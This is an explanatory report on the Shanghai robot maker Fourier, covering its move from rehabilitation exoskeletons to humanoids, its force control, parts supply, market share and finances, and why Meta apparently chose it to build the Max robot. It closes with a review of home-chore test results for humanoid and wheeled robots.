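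Fourier's first leg exoskeleton, the X1, appeared in 2017. Its own timeline describes the X1 as the first of its type in commercial use in mainland China. The company was late by world standards, since its Israeli competitor ReWalk Robotics dates from 2001, according to KrASIA's *Robot devices give patients a chance to walk again*. In 2020 Fourier added RehabHub, a set of machines for training the arms, legs, balance and coordination.

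Hospitals and local clinics still use this equipment. The Shanghai government's *Intelligent robots aid elderly rehabilitation in Shanghai* (2026) describes a stroke patient in their 60s, paralyzed on the left side, who trained with an exoskeleton, an arm robot and a digital therapy system from Fourier. After two months the patient could eat independently and walk with a walker. Human therapists also treated the patient, so it is unclear from this one case how much the robots contributed.

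Fourier offers more than 40 products and has served over 2,000 hospitals and institutions in 40 countries and areas, according to *Fourier*, a World Intellectual Property Organization profile that relies heavily on the company's own account. "Served" could mean supplying a single machine in some of these places. Even so, Fourier had much more experience than most humanoid startups in selling robots that touch people.

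### How force control works

Force control, which lets a joint yield when it meets resistance, is the most useful technique Fourier could carry over from exoskeletons to humanoids.

Many factory robots use position control instead. The controller measures how far a joint is from its target and drives the motor to close the gap. If someone's arm is in the way, the gap stays open, so the robot keeps pushing, possibly as hard as the motor allows. Position control works well for welding car doors behind a fence, but it could injure a patient whose leg is strapped to the machine.

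With force control, the controller also regulates how hard the joint pushes. One common form, impedance control, makes the motor imitate a spring and a damper:

*τ* = *K*(*θ*ₜ − *θ*) + *B*(*ω*ₜ − *ω*)

Here *τ* is the torque, or turning force, at the joint. The target and actual angles are *θ*ₜ and *θ*, and the target and actual speeds of rotation are *ω*ₜ and *ω*. The stiffness *K* determines how strongly the joint resists being pushed away from its target, and the damping *B* keeps it from bouncing.

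Suppose a muscle spasm stops a patient's knee 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of the target. Ignoring damping, a soft joint with a *K* of 50 newton-meters per radian pushes with 10 newton-meters, about the effect of a 2.5-kilogram weight on the ankle. A stiff joint with a *K* of 1,000 pushes with 200 newton-meters, roughly what a strong adult's thigh muscles can produce. Therapists can also lower *K* as a patient recovers, so the patient does more of the work. According to CR Expo, a rehabilitation trade fair, the X1 adjusts the leg's path and the amount of help in response to the force the user applies.

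The formula is simple, but gears make it hard to apply. A small motor needs a gearbox to produce enough torque, and a gearbox with a ratio of *N* makes the motor's inertia feel *N*² times as large to someone pushing on the joint. At a ratio of 100, it feels 10,000 times as large, so the joint hardly moves even when the software is set to let it yield. Engineers can use a larger motor with less gearing or put a force sensor after the gearbox, but both options add cost, and the larger motor also adds weight.

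Companies that make rehabilitation machines have to solve these problems early, because the machines are always in contact with a patient whose movements are hard to predict. A humanoid faces the same problems when its foot lands on an uneven floor or a child runs into it. But force control isn't unique to Fourier. Its competitor Unitree, for example, had to develop shock-absorbing joints for its four-legged robots. Exoskeletons don't have to find or pick up a cup on a crowded table, so Fourier's medical work was probably better preparation for building Max's legs than its hands.

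### From the GR-1 to the GR Nano

Fourier started its humanoid project in 2019, and an early prototype stood and walked without a tether in 2022, according to Lucia (2026), in *Why Meta Turned to China’s Fourier for Its Humanoid Robot*. These are the main robots that followed:

| Robot | Introduced | Height | Weight | Main intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | July 2023 | 1.65 m | 55 kg | Industry, care, research and housework |
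| GR-2 | 2024 | 1.75 m | 63 kg | Research and software development |
| N1 | April 2025 | 1.3 m | 38 kg | Open-source development |
| GR-3 | August 2025 | 1.65 m | 71 kg | Companionship and care |
| GRW | July 2026 | 1.16 to 1.65 m | About 160 kg | Work in warehouses, factories and offices |

The GR-1 was new for Fourier because it had to balance itself and had no patient inside it. *China's Fourier Intelligence Debuts General-Purpose Humanoid Robot at World AI Conference* (Xu, 2023) reports the company's proposed uses, which cover nearly everything a humanoid might do. This breadth suggests that Fourier had not yet settled on a customer. Fourier said the robot could walk at 5 kilometers per hour and carry up to 50 kilograms, according to JW Insights' *China tech startup Fourier Intelligence launches humanoid robot at Shanghai AI event*. That load is almost the robot's own weight, so the robot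 may not be able to carry it while walking. Fourier Intelligence shortened its name to Fourier in the same year, though many outlets still use the old one.

Fourier aimed the GR-2 at people who wanted to program and train a robot themselves. It had 53 joints, more than the GR-1, and newer motor units. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, also lists optional hands that can each move in 12 independent ways. Fourier ran the wiring inside the body and made the parts more modular, which should make repairs easier.

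The GR-3 was the first robot in its series that Fourier designed mainly for companionship and care. It has four microphones and 31 pressure sensors that detect touch. Simple commands trigger fast, fixed responses, while a language model handles longer conversations. TechNode (2025) reported at the launch that Fourier expected nursing homes and rehabilitation centers to use it. The GR-3 is about 15 centimeters taller and 23 kilograms heavier than Max, so Meta's robot would need at least a much lighter body.

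Fourier brought two newer robots to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The GR Nano appears in the photograph that Liu and Tao used, and its name suggests a small machine, but coverage of Max gives neither its size nor its purpose. The GRW has two arms on a wheeled base and is meant for heavier loads. A wheeled base stays upright without constant corrections, but it can't climb stairs. Du and Li (2026), in *Wheeled Dual-arm Robot Adapts to Diverse Tasks*, give the GRW's shoulder width as 58.5 centimeters, narrow enough for corridors and warehouse aisles.

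At the same conference, Fourier presented the GR-3 as a home companion that fetches and delivers objects on spoken request. *Fourier Showcases 'Tech + Ecosystem' at WRC 2026* (Li, 2026) describes an exhibit a month later at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, called "A Robot Butler's Day", in which several GR-3s divided up jobs such as home security, delivering items and receiving guests. The robots used semantic mapping, meaning that their maps label rooms and objects as well as walls. Fourier was promoting its own home robot at about the time Meta showed Max to its staff, so it could become Meta's competitor as well as its supplier.

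The jobs in the exhibit were fairly easy for a robot's hands, and Gu has been cautious about what comes next. At the Shanghai conference, Gu argued that old people need robots that can reliably and safely hand over a glass of water, not robots that do flips. Zhou and Guo report in *Humanoid Robots Swap Dance Moves for Household Chores* that Gu also thinks robots will have to learn by exploring the real world before they can cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

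### What Fourier has released openly

Fourier released the N1 as an open-source robot so that other developers could study and modify it. The N1 is small, has 23 joints, and can run at up to 3.5 meters per second, according to Sacra. Laboratories can learn a lot about walking and balance from it, and a fall does less damage than with a full-size robot.

Alongside the N1, Fourier released ActionNet, a dataset for training robots. Such datasets typically pair camera images and joint positions with the movements a robot made during a task. A model trains by predicting the recorded movements from the images, then produces its own in new situations. With the dataset, a laboratory can start without first buying a robot and paying operators. Differences between robots' hands limit how widely others can use the data, as they do with the software Meta wants to license.

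According to WIPO, Fourier makes selected software open but protects its core hardware and industrial designs. In 2025 it registered two designs for the GR-2 internationally, covering markets including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and it has since applied to register the GR-3. These registrations protect a robot's appearance, not the way its joints work. The N1 is something of an exception to Fourier's protection of its hardware, and publishing it probably did little harm to its business, since Fourier wants to sell its larger robots for care and industry.

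### Earlier partners outside China

Fourier opened an office in Singapore in 2018, and Exoskeleton Report's *Fourier Rehabilitation* also lists offices in Malaysia and Australia. Fourier had a joint laboratory with the University of Melbourne, and in January 2020 it signed a memorandum with ETH Zurich to test and improve its exoskeleton platform and arm robots (Fourier, 2020). These rehabilitation research partnerships are evidence that Fourier could work with foreign engineers, but not that it had foreign buyers for humanoids.

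Fourier's connection to Nvidia is more relevant to Max. In 2024 Nvidia named Fourier among the developers working with Project GR00T, its program for humanoid AI models, and researchers later demonstrated household tasks on a GR-1, according to Lucia. In January 2026 Fourier took the GR-3 to the CES trade show in Las Vegas, which Gasgoo's *CES 2026* (2026) describes as its first comprehensive showcase abroad for such uses. Fourier also had another large American customer besides Meta, if Zhang's sources are right about the prototypes for Amazon's cloud division.

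Fourier has a similar arrangement in China with the startup GigaAI. Gasgoo's *Fourier, GigaAI Forge Strategic Partnership* (2026) reports that, under a partnership announced in July 2026, Fourier supplies the robot, components and software tools, while GigaAI supplies the AI models. Fourier therefore regularly supplies robot bodies for other companies' AI, as it reportedly did for Meta.

### Large or small?

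The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Robotics and Automation News (2026) published the market shares, and OODA Loop's *Chinese firms outpace US rivals in 2025 humanoid robot shipments* gives the unit numbers for the top three companies.

| Company | Humanoids shipped in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 39% |
| Unitree | 4,200 | 32% |
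| UBTech | 1,000 | 7% |
| Leju Robotics | About 500 | 4% |
| EngineAI | About 400 | 3% |
| Fourier | About 260 | 2% |

The last three unit numbers are calculated from the rounded shares, so Fourier's could be from about 200 to 325. AgiBot shipped that many in less than a month. Its production reached 15,000 humanoids in June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

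Sixth place in the world is therefore less impressive than it sounds. But CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, puts the American companies Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics in the same range as Fourier, at 150 to 500 robots each. Shipment totals are also a poor guide to revenue or quality, because a small, cheap robot for a classroom counts the same as a full-size one for a hospital.

Fourier's timeline lists the GR-1 as the industry's first mass-produced humanoid, though a few hundred robots a year barely counts as mass production. Building at that volume has given Fourier more than enough experience to make a few prototypes, but a consumer product would need a far larger operation.

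### Investors and the planned share listing

The investment firm IDG Capital backed Fourier early. In 2022 SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led a round of 400 million yuan (about $63 million), joined by Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Another round in January 2025 raised nearly 800 million yuan (about $110 million), and its investors included Shanghai state funds such as Pudong Venture Capital, according to Zhang. Fourier was reportedly valued at 8 billion yuan before this investment, so the new investors would have received about 9% of the company. Sacra also lists a 300 million yuan round led by Runyang Technology in August 2025, but that round is less well documented.

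Some of Fourier's early investors have waited a decade to sell their shares. A Chinese company that wants to list at home normally converts into a joint-stock company, has an investment bank prepare it under the regulator's supervision, and then files a prospectus. Zhang reports that by November 2, 2026, Fourier had completed only the first of these steps. Unitree listed in Shanghai on August 19, the first humanoid maker to do so on the mainland, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Two other competitors, Leju and Deep Robotics, had applied in May.

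A person close to Fourier told Zhang that the company was under considerable financial pressure and had cut some research and development staff. Others in the industry said investors had recently stopped funding robotics companies that lacked a major technical breakthrough. These claims are anonymous. Fourier was still investing in other companies that autumn, and was among the backers of a hardware startup that raised more than 100 million yuan, according to TechNode's *Robot hardware startup YITA secures funding from Galbot and Fourier* (2026). This is only weak evidence of financial health, because Fourier's contribution could have been small.

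If Fourier is short of money, a famous customer might help it persuade investors to buy shares. That makes it easier to believe Zhang's sources, who claim that Fourier paid some of Max's costs. A prospectus would be the best check, because it would have to include Fourier's accounts and information about its largest customers.

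## Why did Meta turn to a company in Shanghai?

Neither Meta nor Fourier has fully explained why they worked together. Fourier could supply a working body quickly and had experience with robots that touch people. It may also have been willing to take a small job that larger companies might have refused. Many of the parts come from China, and Chinese robots are cheaper, but that would explain why Meta went to China, not why it chose Fourier. Several of these reasons could apply at once.

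### Speed

The three-month timeline could be a reason in itself, since Fourier had needed about three years to get its own first humanoid to stand and walk. By modifying an existing robot, Meta's engineers could test their software on legs and arms that already worked.

Being close to suppliers probably helped too. Engineers who change a robot's proportions need new housings, brackets and cables, and the first version of a part often doesn't fit. If a workshop near Shanghai could deliver a revised part in two weeks, while a team in California had to wait four, the Shanghai team could try six versions in twelve weeks and the California team three. These delivery times are invented, but a difference like this would explain why Meta's robotics team, as Liu and Tao report, traveled to China to work with Fourier.

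A fast result doesn't prove that Meta chose Fourier for its speed, and no account mentions a deadline or a slower offer from another company. The best sign that speed mattered to Meta is that work on Max 2 began within weeks of the August showing. But any experienced humanoid maker could have adapted its own robot fairly quickly, so speed would better explain why Meta chose an established manufacturer than why it chose one in Shanghai.

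### Which parts matter, and who makes them?

Many of a humanoid's expensive parts are in its joints. An actuator, the unit that moves a joint, usually combines a motor, sensors, and either a reducer or a screw. A humanoid needs dozens of actuators, so a small difference in the price of each adds up.

| Part | What it does | Some makers outside China | Some Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Turns electricity into rotation | Kollmorgen (US), Maxon (Switzerland) | Moons', Leadshine |
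| Reducer | Turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) | Leaderdrive |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a straight push | Rollvis (Switzerland), Ewellix (Sweden) | Hengli, Beite |
| Force sensor | Measures how hard a joint or hand pushes | ATI (US) | Kunwei, Sunrise Instruments |
| Magnet | Provides the magnetic field inside the motor | MP Materials (US), Shin-Etsu (Japan) | JL Mag, Zhong Ke San Huan |

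These are only examples, and it is not known which companies' parts are in Max.

Reducers are difficult to make well. The strain wave reducer, a common type in robots, has a thin, flexible gear inside a rigid ring. If the flexible gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the joint by two teeth, so the motor has to turn 200 / (202 − 200) = 100 times to turn the joint once. Without friction, this would multiply the torque by 100. But the flexible gear bends every time the motor turns, so it has to survive many millions of bends without cracking.

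Some humanoids, including Tesla's Optimus, also use planetary roller screws, which move a rod in or out. The force is *F* = 2π*ητ*/*L*, where *τ* is the motor's torque, *η* is the efficiency and *L* is the distance the rod moves in one turn. With a torque of 2 newton-meters, an efficiency of 80% and 5 millimeters per turn, the screw pushes with about 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms. The screw's small threaded rollers need hard steel and very accurate grinding to carry that load in a space the size of a shin.

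Magnets are probably the hardest part to get without China, which makes about 90% of the world's strong rare-earth magnets. Motors that run hot often need magnets with a little dysprosium or terbium, and in April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for these. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that month that the restrictions had affected the company's Optimus robot. A company that has its robot built in China can leave finding the magnets to the manufacturer.

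China's electric car industry had already built much of this supply chain. Humanoids and electric cars both need batteries, sensors, actuators and magnets, and Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China’s Humanoid Robotics Moment* describes this overlap as one of the main reasons for the early success of Chinese humanoids. Government support also helped. In Fortune (2025), Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, points to incentives for making components and using robots, and to an official mandate to establish a humanoid "ecosystem" by 2025.

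### What did Meta say about parts?

A Meta spokesperson told The Information, in a reply relayed by 凤凰网, that companies across the industry have difficulty getting some parts in the United States. This is the only on-record statement from either company that comes close to a reason. It is a narrower claim than saying that American parts are too expensive or that nobody in the United States could have built Max.

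The remark also doesn't explain why Meta needed Fourier. A company short of reducers can order them from a Chinese factory and assemble the robot in California. Meta instead had Fourier build all or most of the machine. The spokesperson didn't name any parts, so outsiders can't check which ones Meta couldn't find in the United States.

Meta also had a reason to emphasize a shortage of parts. By late October the United States had banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, and citing a shortage sounds better than saying it preferred a Chinese robot. But the shortage is easy to believe. The California humanoid maker 1X makes its own motors, batteries and transmissions to rely less on Chinese suppliers, according to The Rundown AI. It probably wouldn't do all that work if it could easily buy the same parts from American companies.

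### How much cheaper are Chinese parts?

The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for the second generation of Tesla's Optimus robot would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them, or about 2.8 times as much.

How much this matters depends on how many robots Meta wants:

- For ten prototypes, the difference is $850,000, which Meta would hardly notice.
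- For 100,000 home robots, it is $8.5 billion, which would matter even to Meta.

Cost is a weak explanation for Meta's choice of Fourier for Max, though it could be a strong one for a later product. When a company builds only a few prototypes, the engineers' time usually costs much more than the parts. A team of twenty engineers, at $300,000 each per year, would cost $1.5 million in three months.

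The estimate is an imperfect guide to Max's costs because Optimus is larger and Tesla designed it for factory work. The comparison also depends on replacing every Chinese supplier, whereas a manufacturer might replace only the ones that cause trouble. Prices outside China would probably fall if more companies there ordered parts in large numbers. 1X expects to charge about $20,000 for its home robot, NEO, which is less than half of Morgan Stanley's lower figure for the parts alone. Either NEO needs much cheaper parts than Optimus, or 1X is prepared to lose money on each robot at first.

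Other claims about cost are vaguer. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Liu and Tao that Chinese robots cost "only a fraction" of comparable American ones, but gave no figures. The Chinese state owns the newspaper that printed the remark. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports a more moderate claim by an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, that Chinese manufacturers had been cutting costs faster than most foreign competitors.

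Zhang argues instead that because Meta doesn't plan to build its own production line, using a Chinese company's existing design and suppliers is its cheapest way to test a prototype quickly. This seems right, because it saves Meta from hiring a large mechanical engineering team. Max was even cheaper for Meta if Fourier paid part of the bill, as Zhang's industry sources claim. But a subsidy to win a customer wouldn't show that robots are cheap to build in Shanghai.

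### Most humanoids come from China

Most companies that already build humanoids are Chinese. According to the bank Barclays, China accounted for about 85% of humanoid deployments worldwide in 2025. ABC News also gives roughly 85%, but as the market share of Chinese-made humanoids, which can be deployed in other countries too. Both figures are plausible, because the six Chinese companies in Omdia's earlier estimates together accounted for about 87% of shipments.

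Omdia has since raised its 2025 estimate from about 13,000 humanoids worldwide to about 15,000. Part of the increase comes from Unitree, whose estimate rose from 4,200 to more than 5,000. If Fourier's number hasn't changed, its share is a little under 2%.

These figures are already out of date. AgiBot's total production reached 15,000 humanoids in June 2026, about as many as all companies shipped in 2025. AgiBot shipped 5,168 in 2025, so even if it had built 2,000 before that year, it must have made nearly 8,000 in the first half of 2026. 每经网, the website of China's *National Business Daily*, reported in October 2026 that the five humanoid makers with the highest revenue in the world were all Chinese, so China's lead isn't just the result of selling many small, cheap machines.

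American production is also growing, from a low level. 1X's factory in Hayward, California, can build up to 10,000 NEOs in its first year, though actual output may be lower. The company's target for 2027 is 100,000 a year.

Given the market figures, it is unsurprising that Meta chose a Chinese partner. Fourier is a slightly odd choice, though, because a customer who cared most about volume and price would have gone to Unitree or AgiBot.

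### Could an American or European company have built Max?

Meta did consider an American partner, Figure AI, and held early talks with it as well as with Unitree. *Meta plans major humanoid robotics push* (February 2025), a news summary by TBPN Digest, describes planned partnerships with both companies and says Meta wanted to train robots on hand and body movement data from people using its Quest headsets. No partnership with Figure AI followed, as far as is publicly known, and neither company has explained why.

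One likely obstacle is that Figure AI wants to develop its own AI, and it ended its collaboration with OpenAI that same month to do so. Building a body for Meta's software would have made it a supplier to a competitor. Its investors also included OpenAI and Microsoft, which compete with Meta in AI.

Most of the other well-known Western makers would have been awkward partners for similar reasons. Tesla develops its own AI for Optimus, and Apptronik and Boston Dynamics both work with Google DeepMind. Agility Robotics builds a robot for warehouses rather than a friendly one for the home. Fauna Robotics makes a more suitable robot, Sprout, but Amazon owns the company. The German company Neura Robotics also makes humanoids, but no account mentions any contact with Meta.

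1X is the most interesting alternative because its robot, NEO, is close to what Meta seems to want. 1X pitches NEO for light household tasks, and it runs on Jetson Thor, as Max does. NEO also shows that an American factory can build a home humanoid. But 1X sells its own robot with its own AI, so it has little reason to help Meta develop a rival. Meta needed a partner that could build a humanoid and was willing to leave the AI to someone else. Fourier met both conditions, as its agreement with GigaAI shows.

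Meta could also have built the robot alone. But heise's *Humanoid robots conquer Silicon Valley*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta did not at first plan to develop robots itself and that buying Assured Robot Intelligence did not give it a ready-to-use robot. Meta had its own hardware group, but there is no public evidence that the group had a walking humanoid by spring 2026.

Hintze points out that working with Fourier saves Meta from designing important hardware but makes it rely to some extent on a Chinese company. If Fourier ran out of money or the US and Chinese governments blocked the work, Meta would need someone else who understood the joints and their control software. That risk may be acceptable for a research machine.

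### Nvidia also used a Chinese body

In June 2026 Unitree announced the H2 Plus, a humanoid it developed with Nvidia as a reference design, which is a complete, working example that other developers can use or copy. Unitree contributed the body, and Nvidia contributed Isaac GR00T, its development platform for robot AI.

Like Meta's, the arrangement combines an American company's AI technology with a Chinese company's machine that can already walk. American researchers had been doing the same on a smaller scale. Fortune reports that they buy Unitree's relatively cheap robots to test their own software.

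Nvidia sells computers to nearly every robot maker, so it benefits if many laboratories use the same robot, and the H2 Plus is public. Meta instead wanted its own robot, with a different head, face and proportions, which it showed only to employees. It could have tested walking or grasping on a standard Unitree robot, but for a custom one it needed a manufacturer that would let its engineers change the design.

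Nvidia's choice still suggests that Meta was responding to conditions across the whole industry, as Meta's spokesperson said. Nvidia has plenty of money and knows almost every robot company in the world, and it also chose a Chinese robot body.

### Why Fourier and not Unitree or AgiBot?

The most charitable explanation is that Fourier suited the project because it had used force control on patients for years and had worked on the GR-3. Unitree, one of the large Chinese makers, is better known for fast, athletic robots.

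But no source close to the project gives this as the reason. It also fits poorly with Meta's earlier talks with Unitree, which had no comparable background in care.

Meta may have ruled out Unitree for political reasons. By late July 2026, the Pentagon had put Unitree on a list of companies that it believes aid or have ties to China's military. Beijing disputes that view. It is unclear whether Meta had already chosen Fourier by then, though Meta's lawyers could have anticipated the risk.

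Fourier's size may also have been an advantage. AgiBot was building thousands of robots and had little reason to interrupt that work for a few samples. Fourier was much smaller and, if Zhang's sources are right, wanted famous customers enough to pay for them. Such a company is more likely to let a customer's vice president work in its factory for two months. This would explain, as the market figures can't, why a leading technology company picked the sixth-largest manufacturer.

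### What do the job postings imply?

Meta's autumn job postings in China are evidence that it next wanted to take robots from prototypes to mass production. The Shanghai job was for a supplier development engineer, who would mainly help with that transition, 凤凰网 reports. Such engineers typically visit factories, check whether they can make a part accurately in large numbers, and help them fix problems. In Shenzhen, China's center for electronics manufacturing, Meta was looking for a technical project manager as well as the product design engineer.

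A company that designs and makes a robot for a customer normally deals with the suppliers itself, so Meta would have little need for its own supplier engineer if it only wanted a few more samples from Fourier. The posting suggests that Meta wants direct relationships with the factories that make the parts. Those relationships would support Meta's statement about parts and make Fourier easier to replace later.

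The postings have two weaknesses as evidence. Meta published them after Fourier had built Max, so they can't show why Meta chose Fourier. Many hardware job advertisements also mention mass production, including some for products that never reach it.

### Which explanation has the best evidence?

Ranked by the evidence for them, the explanations come out roughly like this:

1. **Parts.** Meta's spokesperson brought up the shortage on the record, and the behavior of 1X and Nvidia fits it. It explains China much better than it explains Fourier.
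2. **Speed.** The three months come from unnamed people, but it is clear how Fourier's existing robots would have made that possible.
3. **Fourier's willingness.** Zhang's sources are anonymous and may be biased. Their account is specific, though, and explains the choice of a small company.
4. **Cost.** Chinese parts are clearly cheaper, but the saving on a few prototypes is too small to have decided the matter.
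5. **Experience with touch.** This is a sensible reason that outsiders have inferred from Fourier's history.

The parts shortage is the best-documented reason, but it may not have been the most important. Meta could have bought Chinese parts without a Chinese partner, so the shortage alone would not have led it to Fourier. Meta most likely wanted a walking robot that it could redesign within months, and few companies outside China had one and were willing to let Meta supply the AI.

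## How close are humanoid robots to doing housework?

Humanoids can now do a few chores without help in homes that are new to them, but in a large test in September 2026 they failed almost half the time. A wheeled robot has folded laundry much more reliably. Meta has published no test results for Max, so the best evidence for judging its goal of a household robot is how similar machines have performed.

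### Why homes are harder than warehouses

Roboticists interviewed for *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI, say warehouse robots already pick up varied items with more than 99% reliability. But a warehouse owner can choose the lighting and shelves to suit the robot, and keep people out of its way. A family won't rebuild its kitchen for a robot, and the same room can look quite different at breakfast and at bedtime.

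Many household objects are also soft. Six numbers describe where a mug is: three for its position and three for the way it is turned. A towel can bend anywhere, so a rough description using a 10-by-10 grid of points needs 300 numbers, and the robot can't see the parts that lie underneath. Other objects are hidden, such as a fork under a plate, and the robot has to move something to find them.

People and pets make housework harder for a robot because they move while it is working. A robot carrying a pan across the kitchen may have to change its plan when a toddler walks in. A legged robot also has to avoid stepping on a sock or a toy car. Stairs leave it little room for error, and Max 2 is reportedly getting extra sensors for them.

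Sandle puts perception first in the November commentary on Max, whose headline includes the phrase "first it must learn to see". This order is sensible, since a robot can't step around something it hasn't noticed, but a robot can still fail after finding the right object. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the robot sometimes dropped a bowl just before it reached the microwave. Among the simplest tasks, it did worst at turning off a stove and closing a blender lid, which both take precision.

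### How small errors add up

A chore usually has many steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If a robot gets each step right with probability *p*, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a chore of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps:

- At 98% per step, it succeeds 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time.
- At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 0.999²⁰ = 98% of the time.

The first robot fails at one chore in three and the second at one in fifty, but a short video of either would probably show no mistakes.

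Recovering from mistakes helps a lot. Suppose the 98% robot detects half of its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those steps. Its chance of success per step rises to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 98.98%, and it completes the chore 81% of the time. If it detects every mistake, it completes the chore 99% of the time. A fairly clumsy robot can therefore be useful if it checks its work, as long as its mistakes are reversible, such as dropping a sock rather than smashing a glass.

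The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A robot that has trouble seeing transparent objects may fail with every glass and never with a plate.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The strongest evidence for humanoids comes from Figure AI, the California company that Meta once considered as a partner. On September 17, 2026, its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its new AI model, Helix 2.5. The robots had three chores, and 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* describes what counted as success:

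- **Tidying a living room.** The robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys.
- **Making a bed.** It had to pull the pillows and the corners of the quilt to the top third of the bed, and leave the bedding flat.
- **Folding towels.** It had to fold them completely and put them in a basket.

Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person intervened even once for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

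This strict scoring makes the robot look worse at individual movements than it is. If tidying succeeded at the overall rate of 56%, and each of the 14 toys was equally hard, the robot put away each toy correctly about 96% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). But the 56% will matter more to someone who wants all the toys off the floor.

Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which usually means that a model does something without specific training for it. Here the homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. That may be part of why the result is disputed. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), industry peers say the model doesn't generalize at all. That seems too strong, because making an unfamiliar bed in an unfamiliar room is a form of generalization. But it isn't evidence that the robot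 could clean a bath without more training.

Figure also tested a model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without pretraining on Index, its large dataset of human behavior. That model succeeded only 9% of the time. Since only the pretraining differed, this is good evidence that robots can learn a great deal from recordings of people. The result matters to Meta because Assured Robot Intelligence, the startup it bought in May, used that approach. Physical Intelligence, another California robotics company, found in 2025 that variety in the training data also matters. When it left out data from robots in many other homes, its π0.5 model's success rate on tasks similar to its training fell from 83% to 57%.

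Meta would need a lot of recordings to copy Figure. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. That is equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock.

The robots aren't very slow. In Figure's video, tidying a living room took about a minute and a half, and folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At one point the robot failed to grasp an object, changed its angle and tried again. This kind of recovery helps a lot in the calculation above.

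Figure ran the test itself and chose the homes and chores. The evaluation was blind, which reduces the risk of biased scoring, but an outside group has more reason to look for chores the robot can't do. Rented homes are also probably easier than occupied ones because they have less clutter and no pets.

Still, progress has been quick. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had to train on data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much data about the chores. Figure's video *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids using the earlier model to tidy a bedroom together in two minutes, but one successful run is little evidence of how often they would succeed.

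### A wheeled robot that folds laundry

In July 2026, the robotics startup Sunday reported a much higher success rate for one chore, folding laundry. Its robot Memo worked autonomously in homes that were new to it and correctly folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). Sunday used the same model in every home.

The test covered nine types of garment, including inside-out pants and clothes that started in a pile on the floor. Memo folded all 98 pairs of shorts and 99% of 312 T-shirts. Its success rate was lower for blouses, but it failed with only one of 19. Rivière and Denain reported in February that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of harder items such as jeans. The companies' tests differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of progress.

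Memo took a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds per garment, so a basket of 20 would take about 45 minutes. With a 99.1% success rate per garment, its chance of folding all 20 correctly would be about 83%. That is good enough for most people, because they can refold a shirt in a few seconds, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for turning off a stove.

Sunday reported these results itself, as Figure did with its own. Sunday also says that a single training example can teach its model a new behavior that works in unfamiliar homes. If that is right, the model could learn other chores quickly, but the 99.1% result applies only to laundry.

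Memo has two arms on a wheeled base and a spine that extends, so it can fold clothes without having to balance. Its success, though it isn't a humanoid, suggests that a home robot doesn't need legs for many of the most useful chores, which weakens the case for a legged robot like Max. Legs mostly help in homes with stairs or very narrow spaces.

### Which chores are still out of reach?

Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks in February 2026, counting any type of robot:

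| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Main weakness at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | No commercial use with a full range of clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robots often failed on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot could do the whole job |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves |
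| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken the bag out of its bin and closed it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had made a complete pasta dish or salad |

The tests by Figure and Sunday strengthen the case for the first two. They don't cover the other four, where robots have to deal with water, food waste, heat or several kinds of work in a row.

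*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) showed a Unitree humanoid clearing up a kitchen it had never seen. The robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons, and used its memory of the room to fetch medicine that was out of view. An OpenAI model directed it by choosing from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, grasping and opening drawers. The model called these skills directly, without a robot foundation model in between.

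This is encouraging for Meta because its strength is in agents like Muse, but the agent can only combine skills that the robot already has. HomeBody's videos show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

### What simulated kitchens add

Researchers can run thousands of trials in a simulator without breaking any plates, so simulated kitchens give a more detailed picture of what goes wrong. *ZimaBlue* (2026), published in September, reports 50 attempts at each of 50 tasks from RoboCasa365. Its model averaged 78% on simple tasks such as opening a drawer. On longer ones the results varied widely:

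| Simulated task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scrubbing a cutting board | 90% |
| Loading a dishwasher | 54% |
| Preparing coffee | 22% |
| Searing meat | 16% |
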